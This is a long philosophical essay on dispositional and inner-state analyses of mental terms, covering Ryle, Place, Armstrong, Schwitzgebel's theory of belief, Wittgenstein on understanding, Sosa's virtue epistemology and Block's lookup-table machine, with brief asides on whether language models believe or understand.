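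Not every statement that combines an event with a readiness means that the event exercises the readiness. Ryle mentions "he is now being immunised", which reports something happening now but is true only if certain things are true of the man's future. If a nurse mistakenly injects salt water into a man who is already immune, he is having an injection and would resist the disease, but the nurse is not immunising him, because the injection does not produce his immunity. The manifestation analysis therefore fits migrating and driving carefully, but not immunising, where the event must produce the readiness.

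### Place on paying attention

Ullin Place thought Ryle was right about most mental words but wrong about attention. In "The Concept of Heed" (1954), Place argued that paying attention is an activity inside a person, of the kind Ryle had tried to do without. If so, the inner-state analysis is correct for statements such as "he is listening", whether or not it is correct for statements about birds.

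Place points out that people attend to things in their surroundings as well as to what they are doing, as when they watch, listen or savour. This is a problem for Ryle's suggestion that we replace heed verbs with adverbs such as "carefully". If a man is sitting still and listening to a blackbird, it is hard to find another activity for the adverb to describe. Place adds that Ryle seems to accept that watching and listening involve having sensations, which other people cannot observe. According to Place, he and Ryle therefore disagree only about attention to bodily activities such as driving.

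Place argues that paying attention to an activity is not the same as being disposed to do it well. A beginner may attend closely to every movement and still have no idea how to succeed. An expert trying to hit a ball will miss it if he attends to the muscles in his arm instead of the ball.

These examples show that attention is not a disposition to succeed at the task in hand, but it could still involve some kind of readiness. The beginner may be ready to follow the instructor's next remark, and the expert could probably tell us a lot about his arm. Ryle could say that what the batsman is ready for depends on what he is attending to, just as the proof-reader and the pupil are ready for different tests.

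Place's stronger argument is that people can often describe what is going on in them while it is happening. He thought Ryle had avoided asking what these occurrences are, and suggested that they might be brain processes. He compared this with the discovery that lightning is a motion of electric charges, which tells us about lightning but not what the word means. He intended the suggestion to allow for an inner process without bringing back the ghost in the machine.

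J. L. Austin, another Oxford philosopher, made a similar complaint in his 1950 review of *The Concept of Mind*, quoted in Dennett's *Re-Introducing The Concept of Mind*. According to Austin, Ryle had persuaded himself that he needed to show that private episodes do not occur at all. Austin thought it would have been enough to show that they are not mysterious causes of our bodily movements and that philosophers had exaggerated their number.

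We can accept that there is an inner process and still reject the inner-state analysis, which also says that the person's readiness is merely evidence of that process. That further claim is hard to believe about understanding. Ryle considers someone who feels a "click of comprehension" on hearing an argument and then finds that he cannot paraphrase it, illustrate it or expand on it. This person would withdraw his claim to have understood the argument, even though he did feel the click. We would also allow that someone else had understood the argument if she could answer all the examination questions about it but had felt no click.

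A defender of the inner-state analysis can reply that the click was the wrong inner event, and that the right one is a brain state we have not yet identified. The defender may be right, but the obvious way to identify that state is to look for the one that enables people to paraphrase the argument and answer questions about it. Their readiness to do these things is then part of what makes it the right state to call understanding.

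### Armstrong's demand for a present state

The philosopher David Armstrong extended the idea of inner states much further than Place had. In *A Materialist Theory of the Mind* (1968), he argued that dispositions cause their manifestations and must therefore exist before and independently of them. If a glass breaks because it is brittle, it must already be in some state when the stone hits it, and facts about what would happen in the future cannot be that state. Armstrong identified the brittleness with the glass's molecular structure, and he likewise held that beliefs and desires are states of the brain.

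Peter Geach had put a similar point to Ryle in *Mental Acts* (1957). He said that a physicist would lose patience with anyone who told her not to look for a difference between magnetised and unmagnetised iron, on the grounds that they differ only in which conditionals are true of them. Ryle may have believed that there need be no underlying difference. Place reports that, according to C. B. Martin, who discussed the matter with Ryle in 1953, Ryle agreed with H. H. Price that a disposition need not have a categorical basis. Price thought that some mental dispositions might be "ultimate". Geach replied that, if so, scientists who look for such differences may just have been lucky so far, like a gambler with an unsound system.

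A better reply for Ryle is that Armstrong and Geach are answering a different question from his. Dennett's comparison with a bank helps explain the difference. When a bank tells a customer her balance, it tells her roughly which payments it is disposed to make on her behalf and what it will charge her. The bank must have some mechanism for keeping track of this, but the statement is not about that mechanism, and she could be a financial genius without knowing how it works. On this view, "he is driving carefully" implies that the driver has some working mechanism only in the way that a bank statement implies that the bank has one.

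Place answers Geach in a similar spirit in *Collected Papers on Brain, Mind and Consciousness* (1969). We can explain why some pins have stuck to an iron bar by saying that the bar is magnetised, but to explain why the bar is magnetised, we have to describe its atoms. A disposition can explain a particular event but not itself. The doctor in Molière overlooks this when he says that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive power". His answer would be acceptable if someone had asked why one particular man fell asleep after smoking opium.

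Place agrees with Armstrong about causes, though. Ryle thought that only events could be causes, so he denied that we give a cause when we say that a glass broke because it was brittle. Place replies that the glass would not have broken if it had been less brittle. The stone hitting the glass was the event that triggered the breaking, and the brittleness was a standing condition, but Place counts both as causes.

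Place nevertheless denies that the brittleness is identical with the structure that explains it. He gives the example of a car engine, whose dimensions and construction cause its horsepower but are not identical with it. He holds that brain states similarly underlie beliefs without being identical with them.

Dennett's bank also helps show how far Ryle's reply goes. Suppose a customer with plenty of money in her account writes a cheque to her landlord. On the day it arrives, a clerk who has not seen the cheque confuses her with someone else and sends the landlord the same sum. The landlord has his money, and the bank was disposed to honour her cheque, but it has not done so. We can understand this without knowing how the bank's computers work. But whether the bank honoured the cheque depends on how the payment came about, and anyone checking would have to find out what happened inside the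 bank.

So I think Ryle is right that a mixed statement need not specify the underlying mechanism, but wrong if he means that its truth never depends on what happens inside. Armstrong's definition of a mental state as a "state of the person apt for bringing about a certain sort of behaviour" is also closer to Ryle's view than it first appears. If a person is in such a state, something follows about what they would do in suitable circumstances, so the definition includes the readiness that the inner-state analysis treated as mere evidence. Place calls the difference between Armstrong and Ryle "wafer thin". If we add that the state must produce the present event through its exercise, and not through some accident such as attracting a hawk, we have a version of the manifestation analysis.

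### The event, the readiness and the link

To establish that a bird is migrating, we need evidence that it is flying south, that it is ready for a suitable range of circumstances, and that it is exercising this readiness in its present flight. We can establish the first by watching the bird. For the second, we need to know how this bird or similar birds behave at other times. The third is usually the hardest to establish, and the best way is often to see what the bird does when something changes during the flight. Suppose a hawk is chasing a swallow south. If the hawk gives up and the swallow carries on south for another fifty miles, we can be fairly sure that the swallow is migrating now, though it may not have been when it took off.

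The teacher who says that the girl understands the page about the tides faces the same problem. Suppose she learned about tides last year, and today she is moving her eyes along the lines while thinking about lunch. If he asks her why there are two high tides a day, she will give an excellent answer. She is looking at the page and can answer his questions, but she is not following the text. A language model that has memorised an answer may mislead a questioner in a similar way.

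The teacher would do better to ask about something she could have learned only from this page, such as how high the tide rises in the harbour it describes. Or he could give her a copy with "moon" and "sun" swapped. If she doesn't notice the mistake, he has some reason to think that she isn't using what she knows about tides to follow the page. More questions about last year's lesson would not have shown him this, however many she got right.

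## Belief as present judgment and as standing disposition

The girl who is thinking about lunch can answer questions about the tides, but she is not following the page. The opposite can happen with belief, when someone sincerely judges that something is so but lacks much of the readiness we would expect to go with that judgment. Whether that person believes it depends on what a belief is. Such cases are Eric Schwitzgebel's main reason for the detailed theory he has built on Ryle's short remarks about thin ice.

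### Matching a stereotype

*A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* uses "stereotype" to mean a cluster of properties that we are apt to associate with a thing. Tigers stereotypically have stripes and four legs, but a three-legged tiger is still a tiger. Some stereotypes consist entirely of dispositions. A hot-tempered person, for example, gets angry over small things and is slow to calm down after a quarrel, and being hot-tempered is just fitting this pattern well enough. Schwitzgebel thinks the same is true of belief. To believe P is "to match to an appropriate degree and in appropriate respects" the stereotype for believing P.

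Suppose Joe believes that there is beer in his fridge. He has behavioural dispositions, such as going to the fridge when he wants a beer. He has phenomenal dispositions, which are dispositions to have conscious experiences, such as feeling surprised if he opened the door and found no beer. He also has cognitive dispositions, such as concluding that there is beer in the house. The list is endless, and people would disagree about borderline cases. No single disposition on it is necessary or sufficient for the belief. Even feeling inward assent to a sentence is not sufficient for believing what it says, because people sometimes assent to sentences they do not understand.

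Since the list includes feelings and private thoughts, the theory avoids some standard objections to behaviourism. Galen Strawson imagined "weather watchers", creatures that have beliefs about the weather but cannot act on them. A behaviourist has trouble accounting for these beliefs, but Schwitzgebel can say that a weather watcher who believes it will stay dry would be surprised by rain. He also doesn't try to define belief in non-mental terms, so he can mention Joe's desires and other beliefs when he describes what Joe is disposed to do.

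### Excuses and in-between cases

If Joe is stingy, he may not tell a thirsty guest about the beer. He can still believe it is there, because the dispositions in a stereotype hold only other things being equal, and his stinginess excuses the silence. Schwitzgebel doubts that anyone could state a rule for telling good excuses from bad ones. In practice, we consider how many of the belief's other dispositions the person is also likely to lack, and how much the failure matters for our purposes. A stingy Joe will go to the fridge as soon as the guest has left. But if Joe understands the question and sincerely says that he has no beer, he would probably also be surprised to find some, so we conclude that he doesn't realise it is there.

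*Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* points out that excuses must have some limit, so some people will have only part of the stereotype for a belief, with no excuse for lacking the rest. Schwitzgebel calls these in-between cases of believing.

Ellen, for example, studied Spanish at school and will readily agree that all Spanish nouns ending in "a" are feminine. She also uses "anarquista" correctly as a masculine noun when she is talking about a male anarchist. She would withdraw the generalisation if the word came to mind, but it usually doesn't. We can say that she believes the generalisation if we want to know which side she would take in an argument about Spanish grammar, but saying so would be misleading if we want to know whether she will make embarrassing mistakes in conversation. Schwitzgebel thinks that once we have described her dispositions, there is no further fact about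 what she really believes.

Ellen states the rule and breaks it, both without hesitation, so her trouble is not low confidence. Someone who is sixty per cent sure of something will hedge whenever the subject comes up.

### Juliet

*Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* describes Juliet, a white philosophy professor who has studied the research on race and intelligence. She judges that the races are equal in intelligence and argues for this sincerely and well. But when she looks round a new class, the black students never seem bright to her. She is more surprised when a black student makes a good point than when a white student does, and her bias affects the marks she gives. On a hiring committee, she needs more evidence to be convinced that an applicant is clever if the applicant is black. She may know all this and be trying to change.

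Her reactions are too widespread for us to excuse them as we excuse Joe's silence. Schwitzgebel therefore says that it is not quite right to say either that she believes the races are equal or that she fails to believe it. If someone asks what she will say in a debate, "she believes it" is a good enough answer. But if she has treated two black students unfairly, one of them may tell the other that she doesn't think black people are as smart as white people. That student does not seem mistaken, even if he has heard her argue the opposite.

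Other philosophers have given more definite answers. Aaron Zimmerman says that Juliet does believe the races are equal, since she is not ignorant of the fact and it would be odd to try to reform her with more arguments. Tamar Gendler agrees, and attributes Juliet's reactions to "aliefs", which are habitual, automatic responses. Gendler argues that beliefs change with the evidence, while aliefs change only with habit. Schwitzgebel thinks Gendler exaggerates the difference. When he starts using a new car park, he soon turns the right way out of his office without thinking. And Juliet's considered view is so closely tied to her politics that new evidence might not easily change it.

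Darrell Rowbottom suggests that in cases like Juliet's a person may switch between the two beliefs. It is then hard to say what Juliet believes while she is mowing the lawn and thinking about neither race nor intelligence. Switching also cannot describe cases where she judges that the races are equal while a student's race is influencing her impression of him, as when she is deliberately trying to correct for that influence.

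### What "she believes it" reports

Many philosophers would call Juliet's judgment an "occurrent belief". Schwitzgebel thinks there are no occurrent beliefs, because people don't believe things in bursts, just as they don't know the date of a battle in bursts. If Armando believes that New York may not exist in two hundred years, he does not stop believing it in any sense when he starts thinking about dinner.

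We could still use "occurrent belief" as a technical term for a passing judgment. Schwitzgebel objects that the term suggests that whoever makes the judgment has the belief. We don't call a vase's breaking "occurrent fragility", partly because things that are not fragile sometimes break. Similarly, Juliet makes the judgment without fully having the belief.

Suppose a colleague hears Juliet arguing for a claim and says, "She believes it." If he means only that she is sincerely judging the claim to be true, he is right. But on that reading, his remark would stop being true when the conversation changed topic, and nobody uses "believe" that way. If he means that she has a standing belief, what he says is only partly true.

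Or he may intend a mixed statement, like "the driver is taking care". He would then be claiming that, in making her present judgment, she is exercising a readiness that also covers how she marks essays and chooses between job applicants. The judgment is real, and she is exercising some readiness in making it, because she reaches the same conclusion whenever the question comes up and can defend it against objections. But this readiness does not extend to her marking. The mixed statement is therefore partly wrong, because it reports her judgment correctly but wrongly predicts how she marks.

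Schwitzgebel's advice to keep "believe" for the standing disposition fits ordinary usage best. But a report of a judgment also implies some readiness, so a judgment is more than an event. If Juliet felt a rush of conviction on saying the words but could not draw any conclusion from them, we would doubt that she had judged anything, much as we doubt that the man who felt a "click of comprehension" had understood the argument. Belief differs in requiring readiness over a much wider range of circumstances, and usually for longer.

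It is hard to say how long a disposition must last to count as a belief. Schwitzgebel imagines meeting a man named Jerry at a party and forgetting his name within a minute. Did he believe that the man's name was Jerry when he said "Nice to meet you, Jerry"? One test is whether he would have given the right name if someone in the hotel lobby had pointed Jerry out. He would if the name were still at the front of his mind, as it was during the introduction, but not if his mind had moved on. The question doesn't specify which to suppose, so Schwitzgebel hesitates to say that there is a definite answer. The same choice arises for a language model after a user gives it his name. Whether the model is disposed to give the name depends on whether we suppose that the introduction is still in its context.

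### Stored representations

The philosophers Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum argue that dispositions of this kind need an explanation, and that stored representations provide it. Just as a fragile glass breaks only when something hits it, they say, a disposition to behave in some way produces behaviour only when a mental event occurs, such as the activation of a representation. A dispositionalist might answer that the disposition's categorical basis causes the behaviour. But nobody has found a brain region for each belief, and if the basis is a stored representation, then the representation explains what the believer does.

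They also discuss an old experiment in which people sorted playing cards. People asked to pick out the spades and clubs were faster and made fewer mistakes than people asked to pick out the cards that were neither diamonds nor hearts, even though these are the same cards. If beliefs are representations with parts, we can explain the difference, because people in the second group have to apply two negations to each card. A dispositionalist can add slow sorting to the stereotype for believing that one has the second task, but that only records the result without explaining it.

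Schwitzgebel replies in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*. He calls his position superficialism because it makes belief depend only on facts near the surface. He does not object to research on mechanisms, but he compares belief with personality. Scientists might discover the arrangement of neurons that makes people extraverted, but an alien with different neurons who sought out company and enjoyed parties in the same way would still be an extravert.

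This is a good reply to the claim that belief consists in having a stored representation, but it does not explain why the second group sorted the cards more slowly. It also leaves a difficulty about explanations that use "because". We may learn no more about mechanisms from "Joe believes there is beer in the fridge" than from a bank statement. But "Joe went to the fridge because he believed there was beer in it" could be false even if he had the belief, since he might have gone only to fetch milk. To find out whether it is true, we may need to know something about what produced his walk, and the representationalist has more to offer on that question.

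Representationalists can also accept Schwitzgebel's in-between cases. Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, use Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's distinction between failing to store a representation and failing to access it. You may once have recalled your friend Konstantin's name instantly, but twenty years later be able only to pick it out of a list. The representation is still stored but has become harder to access. Antonio, by contrast, feels sure in church that there is a higher power, but does not defend religion in debates. He has two conflicting beliefs, and his surroundings determine which of them affects what he says. Ben reads in an email that the bridge on his way to work is closed, but the next morning he drives towards it as usual. He may have kept his old belief that the bridge is open, or he may have driven out of habit without using his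 new belief.

Schwitzgebel can describe all three men as partly matching a stereotype. Moore and Botterill object that this ignores important differences, and they are right that the differences have consequences: a hint may bring back Konstantin's name, but it won't reconcile Antonio's two opinions. Yet Moore and Botterill also accept that it may be indeterminate what someone "really believes", because a representation may affect only one part of the person's thinking or be used only once in a lifetime. These cases therefore don't decide between the two theories, since both allow for them, though the representationalist explains more about how they come about.

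### Beliefs with nothing typical to do

Moore and Botterill have a more basic objection, which they call the argument from interactive function. Most people who believed a cup contained hemlock would not drink from it, but Socrates believed it and drank. Schwitzgebel can say that Socrates' other attitudes excuse him from the usual response. Moore and Botterill answer that the influence of other attitudes is not an exception, because no belief inclines anyone to do anything except in combination with other mental states.

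Moore and Botterill think the theory looks plausible because its defenders choose beliefs that nearly everyone acts on in the same way, such as the belief that it is raining. People act differently on the belief that it is half past six in the morning. One person will leap out of bed to catch a train, and another will pull the duvet back over her head. A list of what people with this belief are disposed to do, given every desire they might have, would never end. Other beliefs are connected with hardly any everyday desires. Someone who believes that Napoleon died on St Helena may be disposed to say so if asked, provided that she wants to be informative, but it is hard to think of much else. Moore and Botterill call this a "quiz-game version of dispositionalism". They conclude that beliefs are information, and that what people do with the information depends on everything else about them.

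Someone who believes that Napoleon died on Saint Helena would also be puzzled by a guidebook that placed his death on Elba, and could infer that he died on an island far from France. These are phenomenal and cognitive dispositions, which Schwitzgebel added to Ryle's list. Moore and Botterill accept that such responses occur but count them as effects of the belief rather than part of it.

Schwitzgebel is also untroubled by the length of the list of dispositions, because he says we can always work out new items as we need them. He imagines someone who thinks plaid dungarees are hideous and puts on a pair to repel an unwanted suitor. On his view, a readiness to do even this is part of the belief. But we can tell that it belongs on the list only because we know what the belief is about and how people reason from beliefs and desires to actions, not because we checked a stereotype we already had.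 Moore and Botterill's objection seems right on this point. The content of the belief holds the dispositions together, and a full account of belief would have to say what gives it that content.

The point about quizzes also affects how we should test for belief. If a language model says that Napoleon died on St Helena, it has shown the least demanding of the dispositions in the stereotype for that belief. To test for more of them, we would have to see whether the model uses the fact when nobody has asked about it, for example by correcting a museum label that says he died on Elba.

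### Judgment as the exercise of belief

A dispositionalist can instead identify the belief that it will rain with the power to judge that it will rain, rather than adding more and more to the list. Judging is the only exercise of that power. Carrying an umbrella is a further effect that occurs when the judgment combines with a wish to stay dry. Similarly, the geese's migrating is the exercise of a power, and the farmer's loss of his wheat is a further effect.

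This proposal avoids several of the objections. It supplies the mental event that Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum say a disposition needs before it can produce behaviour. It also doesn't require a stereotype for the belief that it is half past six, because desires play a part only after the judgment. "She believes it" is related to "she is judging it to be true" as "the sugar is soluble" is related to "the sugar is dissolving". Ben has the belief about the bridge throughout his drive, but does not exercise it until he sees the barrier.

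However, the proposal has trouble with Mary, who would judge that she is less than eighteen feet tall as soon as anyone asked her. If that means she already has the power to make the judgment, then on this proposal she already believes it, along with endlessly many similar things. A defender can appeal to Audi's distinction between having a belief and being disposed to form it, but that distinction is no easier to draw here.

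Katy, who catches the precious glass without thinking, is also a difficult case. If we suppose that she makes an unconscious judgment, we need a way to tell that judgment from any other event in her brain that helps her catch the glass.

Under the proposal, Juliet also believes without qualification that the races are equal, because she has the power to judge that they are and often exercises it. The student who says that she doesn't believe it is therefore wrong. Her reactions must come from something else, perhaps from other judgments that she makes without noticing. Some people will find this more natural than Schwitzgebel's answer, but it makes the belief much less useful for predicting how she will treat her students, which is what the student cares about.

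### With and without conscious experience

All these theories were developed for people, who are conscious. To apply them to machines, we need to know whether any of the dispositions that matter for belief are dispositions to have conscious experiences. According to narrow dispositionalism, none are, so a system could have beliefs without being conscious. According to wide dispositionalism, some are. Schwitzgebel's theory is wide because it includes Joe's disposition to feel surprised at the empty fridge, not just to act surprised.

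Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini apply this distinction to language agents. A language agent is a program that repeatedly calls on a language model and saves observations, plans and conclusions as text, which it can later put back into the model's context. In one experiment, language agents played the inhabitants of a small simulated town. One aimed to hold a Valentine's Day party and invited others, some of whom turned up at the right time. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that on narrow dispositionalism such agents do have beliefs, because they act, plan and draw inferences as believers do. On wide dispositionalism, whether they have beliefs depends on whether they have the relevant conscious experiences, which their behaviour at the party does not settle.

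Even on the narrow view, one successful party is not much evidence. Juliet would do very well if we tested her only in debates. An agent that says the party is at five also has to refuse another invitation for five o'clock and notice if a poster gives the wrong time. Some philosophers would add that it must be able to revise its view in response to evidence. The conclusion is about agents, which can consult a written record, and does not automatically apply to the language model inside them.

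### Superficialism about robots and language models

Schwitzgebel supports superficialism by imagining an alien that sees an advertisement for plaid dungarees on our internet and recoils in horror. It would never buy a pair except as a joke, and it thinks less of anyone who wears them. Its internal workings are as different from ours as possible. He thinks most of us would still say that it believes plaid dungarees are hideous. But if a creature had internal workings as close to ours as possible and none of these tendencies, we would not say that it has the belief.

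He also argues that it would be impractical to reserve "believe" for creatures with our internal workings. If we said that aliens who act, feel and reason as we do only "schmelieve" things, we would soon want a third word for what believers and schmelievers have in common. We would use that word far more than the other two, especially for strangers whose insides we had not examined.

Whether machines can have beliefs depends on what counts as the surface. Schwitzgebel thinks that if only behaviour counts, robots and language models may soon have beliefs and perhaps already do. But behaviourists could disagree about which behaviour is relevant. If a believer must be disposed to move about and act in the world we share, a robot could have beliefs but a model that only produces text could not. If dispositions to use language are enough, the model might have beliefs too.

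Schwitzgebel himself also counts conscious experience as part of the surface, and he says that a system without any could be at most an in-between believer. He reports that most scientists and most of the public think today's systems are not conscious in any meaningful sense. He expects this agreement to break down soon and doubts that anyone will then be able to settle the matter, because every test will rest on assumptions that some experts reasonably reject.

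In the meantime people will want to say things like "the robot thinks the pills are in the second drawer". He therefore proposes the term "belief*" for having the right behavioural dispositions, together with cognitive dispositions that we can describe in terms of behaviour. A language model might have the belief* that Paris is the capital of France, whether or not it is conscious. He says that people may well forget the asterisk when speaking, and that this would be forgivable.

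The asterisk sets aside the question of consciousness, but it doesn't make belief* easy to have. A model that states a rule correctly when asked but regularly breaks it in its own work is somewhere between having the belief* and lacking it, like Ellen with her Spanish nouns. A representationalist who found the rule stored in the weights could instead say that the model has the belief but often fails to access it, even if she agreed with a superficialist about everything the model would do.

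## Knowing and understanding as abilities and as events

Ellen is wrong about Spanish nouns, but she still knows Spanish. She can read a menu, follow the news and get the gender of "anarquista" right during an argument. When we say that she knows the language, we credit her with an ability, and people often have abilities that they describe badly. Ryle compares people who use words well but cannot state the rules for using them to people who know their way round their parish but could not draw a map of it.

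Ryle's example of someone who knows a language is John Doe, who knows French and is asleep. Ryle first suggests that if anyone speaks to Doe in French or shows him a French newspaper, he replies to the point, acts appropriately or translates it correctly into his own language. Ryle then says that this account is too precise. We would not take back the remark that Doe knows French because he failed to reply sensibly when asleep, drunk or in a panic, or because he mistranslated a highly technical treatise. We expect him to cope fairly well with most ordinary tasks. "Knows French" is vague, but Ryle thinks it is no less useful for that.

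There are two kinds of exceptions. Sleep and panic stop Doe from using French that he still has, as the foam stops the fragile glass from breaking. The treatise, by contrast, is too hard for him. So if Doe fails a test, we learn little about his French until we know whether something interfered or the test was too hard.

Knowing French is also different from being able to learn it. Ryle notes that "John Doe can swim" may mean that he has learned to swim and not forgotten, while "Richard Roe can swim" may mean only that he could learn if he were willing to take lessons.

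If we know that Doe knows French and has just read a telegram in French, we can usually infer that he understood it. But he may have been thinking about something else and read it without taking it in.

### Drill and training

Ryle contrasts habits, which we acquire by drill, with intelligent capacities, which we acquire by training. A recruit learns to slope arms by repeating the same motions until he can "do them in his sleep", but nobody expects him to read maps that way. A mountaineer crossing icy rocks in the dark, in a high wind, tests her footholds and is ready for a slip. She tends not to repeat mistakes, and she keeps using new tricks that work. Ryle says that someone exercising a skill "is still learning", because each performance can change the next, whereas a habit repeats the same performance.

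Most skills include some habits. Ryle accepts that training involves plenty of drill, and that even a good reasoner goes through some stages of an argument by rote. A fluent French speaker doesn't think about verb endings. We therefore can't tell from a single phrase whether someone is speaking intelligently, because a parrot might produce the same phrase.

Ryle's remark about learning also needs some care. A man who can no longer form lasting memories might still play chess well. No game would improve his next one, but he could still deal with positions he had never met before, and he would seem to be playing intelligently. If so, responding to the present situation matters more to intelligent play than lasting improvement does. This is relevant to a language model that adapts to what a user has just told it while its weights stay fixed.

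### Following what someone says

Ryle uses a chess example to argue against the theory of the ghost in the machine. Two people watch the same game, but only the one who knows how to play can follow it. A defender of the theory might say that this spectator infers hidden operations in the players' minds from their moves, as we might infer from a railway signal that someone has pulled a lever in the signal-box. Ryle replies that we can look inside signal-boxes but, on this theory, not inside other people's minds, so nobody could ever have found out which moves go with which hidden operations. It would follow that no one has ever understood anyone else.

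Ryle instead holds that following a performance exercises much the same knowledge as giving one. A woman who knows how to tie a clove hitch uses that knowledge when she ties one, imagines tying one, corrects a pupil's attempt, or works out what mistake made a knot slip. A chess player and a spectator following the game both watch for blunders in the player's moves, but the player also has to invent those moves.

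The spectator need not be as good as the player, or be able to explain what he appreciates. A sailor boy may see at once that someone has tied a knot badly but be unable to explain how to tie it correctly. Understanding of this kind comes in degrees, as skills do. An ordinary player partly follows a champion's tactics, whereas a boy either knows or doesn't know that Sussex is an English county. Even misunderstanding takes some competence, since only someone who knows a little Russian can misinterpret a Russian sentence.

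Ryle probably ties understanding a performance too closely to being able to produce one. Some people who have had a stroke understand speech much better than they can produce it. He could reply that they still exercise knowledge of the language when they obey a request or laugh at a joke. But the example shows that we can't infer how well someone understands from how well they perform, and the gap might be just as large in people who perform better than they understand.

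### "Now I can go on"

A spectator follows a game for as long as it lasts, but people also say they understood something in a flash. In *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein (1953) asks how anyone can grasp a word's use in an instant if understanding the word means being able to use it, since that use extends over years.

One suggestion is that when we understand a word, a picture comes to mind. When someone says "cube", I may imagine a drawing of a cube, and the picture seems to settle what I should call a cube. Wittgenstein replies that someone with the same picture could point to a triangular prism and call that a cube, since there is a way of projecting the picture onto the prism. A second picture showing which method of projection to use could also be applied in more than one way.

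He then imagines one person, A, writing down the numbers 1, 5, 11, 19, 29 while another, B, tries to work out the rule. Suddenly B exclaims "Now I can go on!" What happened at that moment? B may have been trying out formulas, and when A wrote 19 he may have hit on

aₙ = n² + n − 1

which the next number, 29, confirmed. Or he may have noticed that the differences between the numbers are 4, 6, 8 and 10. He may have recognised the series as one he knew already. Or he may simply have carried on writing, perhaps with a feeling of "that's easy!", which Wittgenstein compares to a quick intake of breath. In any of these cases B could go on to write 41.

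B can understand the series without thinking of the formula, because he could use the differences between terms instead. He can also think of the formula without understanding the series, for instance if he remembers it from a blackboard but doesn't know what to do with the small n. The feeling of relief isn't understanding either, since people sometimes have it and then get stuck, as with Ryle's "click of comprehension".

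Wittgenstein questions the idea that the real understanding is a further process hidden behind all these. Even if we found something that happened every time, he asks, why should that be the understanding? B said "Now I understand" without checking for any hidden process, and anyone looking for one would first need to know what to look for. The grammar of "understand" also doesn't fit a process, as it didn't with knowing the date of a battle. Wittgenstein jokes that if people know how to play chess only while making a move, it is strange that knowing chess takes so much less time than a game. Similarly, a doctor can ask when your pain got less, but it would be odd for her to ask when you stopped understanding the word "cube".

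These arguments do not rule out a brain state that explains B's success. Wittgenstein says that if we call knowing the alphabet a state of a mental apparatus, we should be able to recognise that state from the apparatus's construction, independently of what the person does. But people can correctly say "Now I understand" before anyone has found such a state, just as they can call Ryle's wire a conductor.

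### What the exclamation does

Wittgenstein suggests that we might call B's exclamation "Now I can go on" a "signal", and he says that we judge whether B used it correctly by what he goes on to do. A teacher who hears it may stop explaining and hand B the chalk. According to Wittgenstein, the circumstances entitle B to say this when the formula occurs to him. For example, he has learned algebra and has used formulas like this one before. But the exclamation does not describe those circumstances, and B is not predicting, from his past experience of similar feelings, that numbers will follow.

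Wittgenstein says that if B claims he can continue the series and then gets stuck, whether we would call him wrong depends on why he got stuck. If a telephone rang and drove the formula out of his head, we might say that he could have gone on a moment ago. If he had confused the series with another one, we would say that he only thought he could.

There is also no fixed number of terms that B must write before we can say that he has understood. Consider someone who had hit on this formula instead:

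aₙ = n² + n − 1 + (n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4)(n − 5)

The added product is zero for each of the first five terms, so this formula also gives 1, 5, 11, 19, 29, but its sixth term is 161, not 41. This person could say "Now I can go on" with the same sincerity and relief, yet be ready to write a different series. So when B says it, he commits himself to far more answers than anyone will ever check.

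We can still say when B came to understand the series, much as we can say when a rubber band lost its elasticity. His ability has a beginning even though having it is not an event. We can therefore use "understand" to say that someone has just gained an ability, as in B's case, or is using one, as when the teacher says the girl understands what she is reading.

### The archer and the two gusts of wind

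To find out whether a soldier who hit the bull's-eye was lucky, Ryle would look at his earlier and later shots, whether he still comes close when the wind strengthens or the target moves, and the advice he gives his neighbour. Most of this evidence concerns whether he is a good marksman. But a good marksman can also make a lucky shot, so Ryle adds that we need to know whether the soldier used his skill on this occasion.

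The epistemologist Ernest Sosa has built a theory of knowledge on the same three elements: success, ability and the connection between them. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of his book *Epistemic Explanations*, an archer's shot is accurate if it hits the target, adroit if it manifests her skill, and apt only if it is accurate *because* it is adroit. Suppose she shoots well, a gust blows the arrow off course, and a second gust blows it back. The shot is accurate and adroit, but it is not apt because it hits the target by luck.

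Sosa treats beliefs as attempts to get at the truth. A belief is accurate if it is true, adroit if it comes from a competence such as good eyesight or careful reasoning, and apt if it is true because of that competence. For Sosa, knowledge is apt belief. An example from Bertrand Russell shows why aptness matters. A man looks at a stopped clock at the minute when it happens to be right. He reads the clock correctly and his belief is true, but he doesn't know the time. Pritchard calls Sosa's idea "compelling" because we seem to place special value on success that is due to ability.

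This account has the same structure as the manifestation analysis of mixed statements, but applied to knowledge. It also has the same weakness, since Sosa's "because" has to exclude cases like Davidson's climber.

Knowledge gained from other people raises a further difficulty. Jennifer Lackey describes a visitor to Chicago who asks the first passer-by he sees for directions to a famous tower. He comes to know where it is, but the passer-by's knowledge of the city mostly explains why he is right. Sosa can reply that an achievement need only come about "sufficiently through competence", and that the visitor contributed enough by asking a sensible adult and understanding the answer. But this leaves unclear how much is enough, since someone who repeats a physicist's sentence without understanding it has also contributed something.

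An archer's shot is over in a second, but John Doe goes on knowing things all night while he sleeps. Sosa replies in *A Virtue Epistemology* (2007) that some performances are sustained over time, such as that of a living statue posing for tourists. The performer's mind may wander without spoiling the performance, and Sosa thinks we can hold a belief in a similar way. The comparison is a little strained, because people keep their beliefs while asleep, but a living statue who fell asleep could not hold the pose for long.

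### Block's table

All these philosophers agree that a single right answer is not enough for understanding. Ned Block argues in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that a system might lack understanding even if it would give a sensible answer to any question.

Block argues against the view that intelligence in conversation is the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks. By "intelligence" he means having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than someone else. English has a finite number of words, and people can type only so much in an hour, so the number of conversations two people could type in that time is finite. Block imagines a large team of programmers who pick out every such conversation in which the second speaker makes sense throughout. To keep the replies consistent, they might ask what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.

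Block imagines a machine that stores all the conversations its programmers choose. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random, and prints its second sentence. When the judge replies, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences and prints the fourth from one of them, and so on for an hour. If the judge asked about the tides, swapped "moon" and "sun", and then asked for a paraphrase, the machine would respond sensibly each time. Yet Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a good pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun for exactly that point in the conversation.

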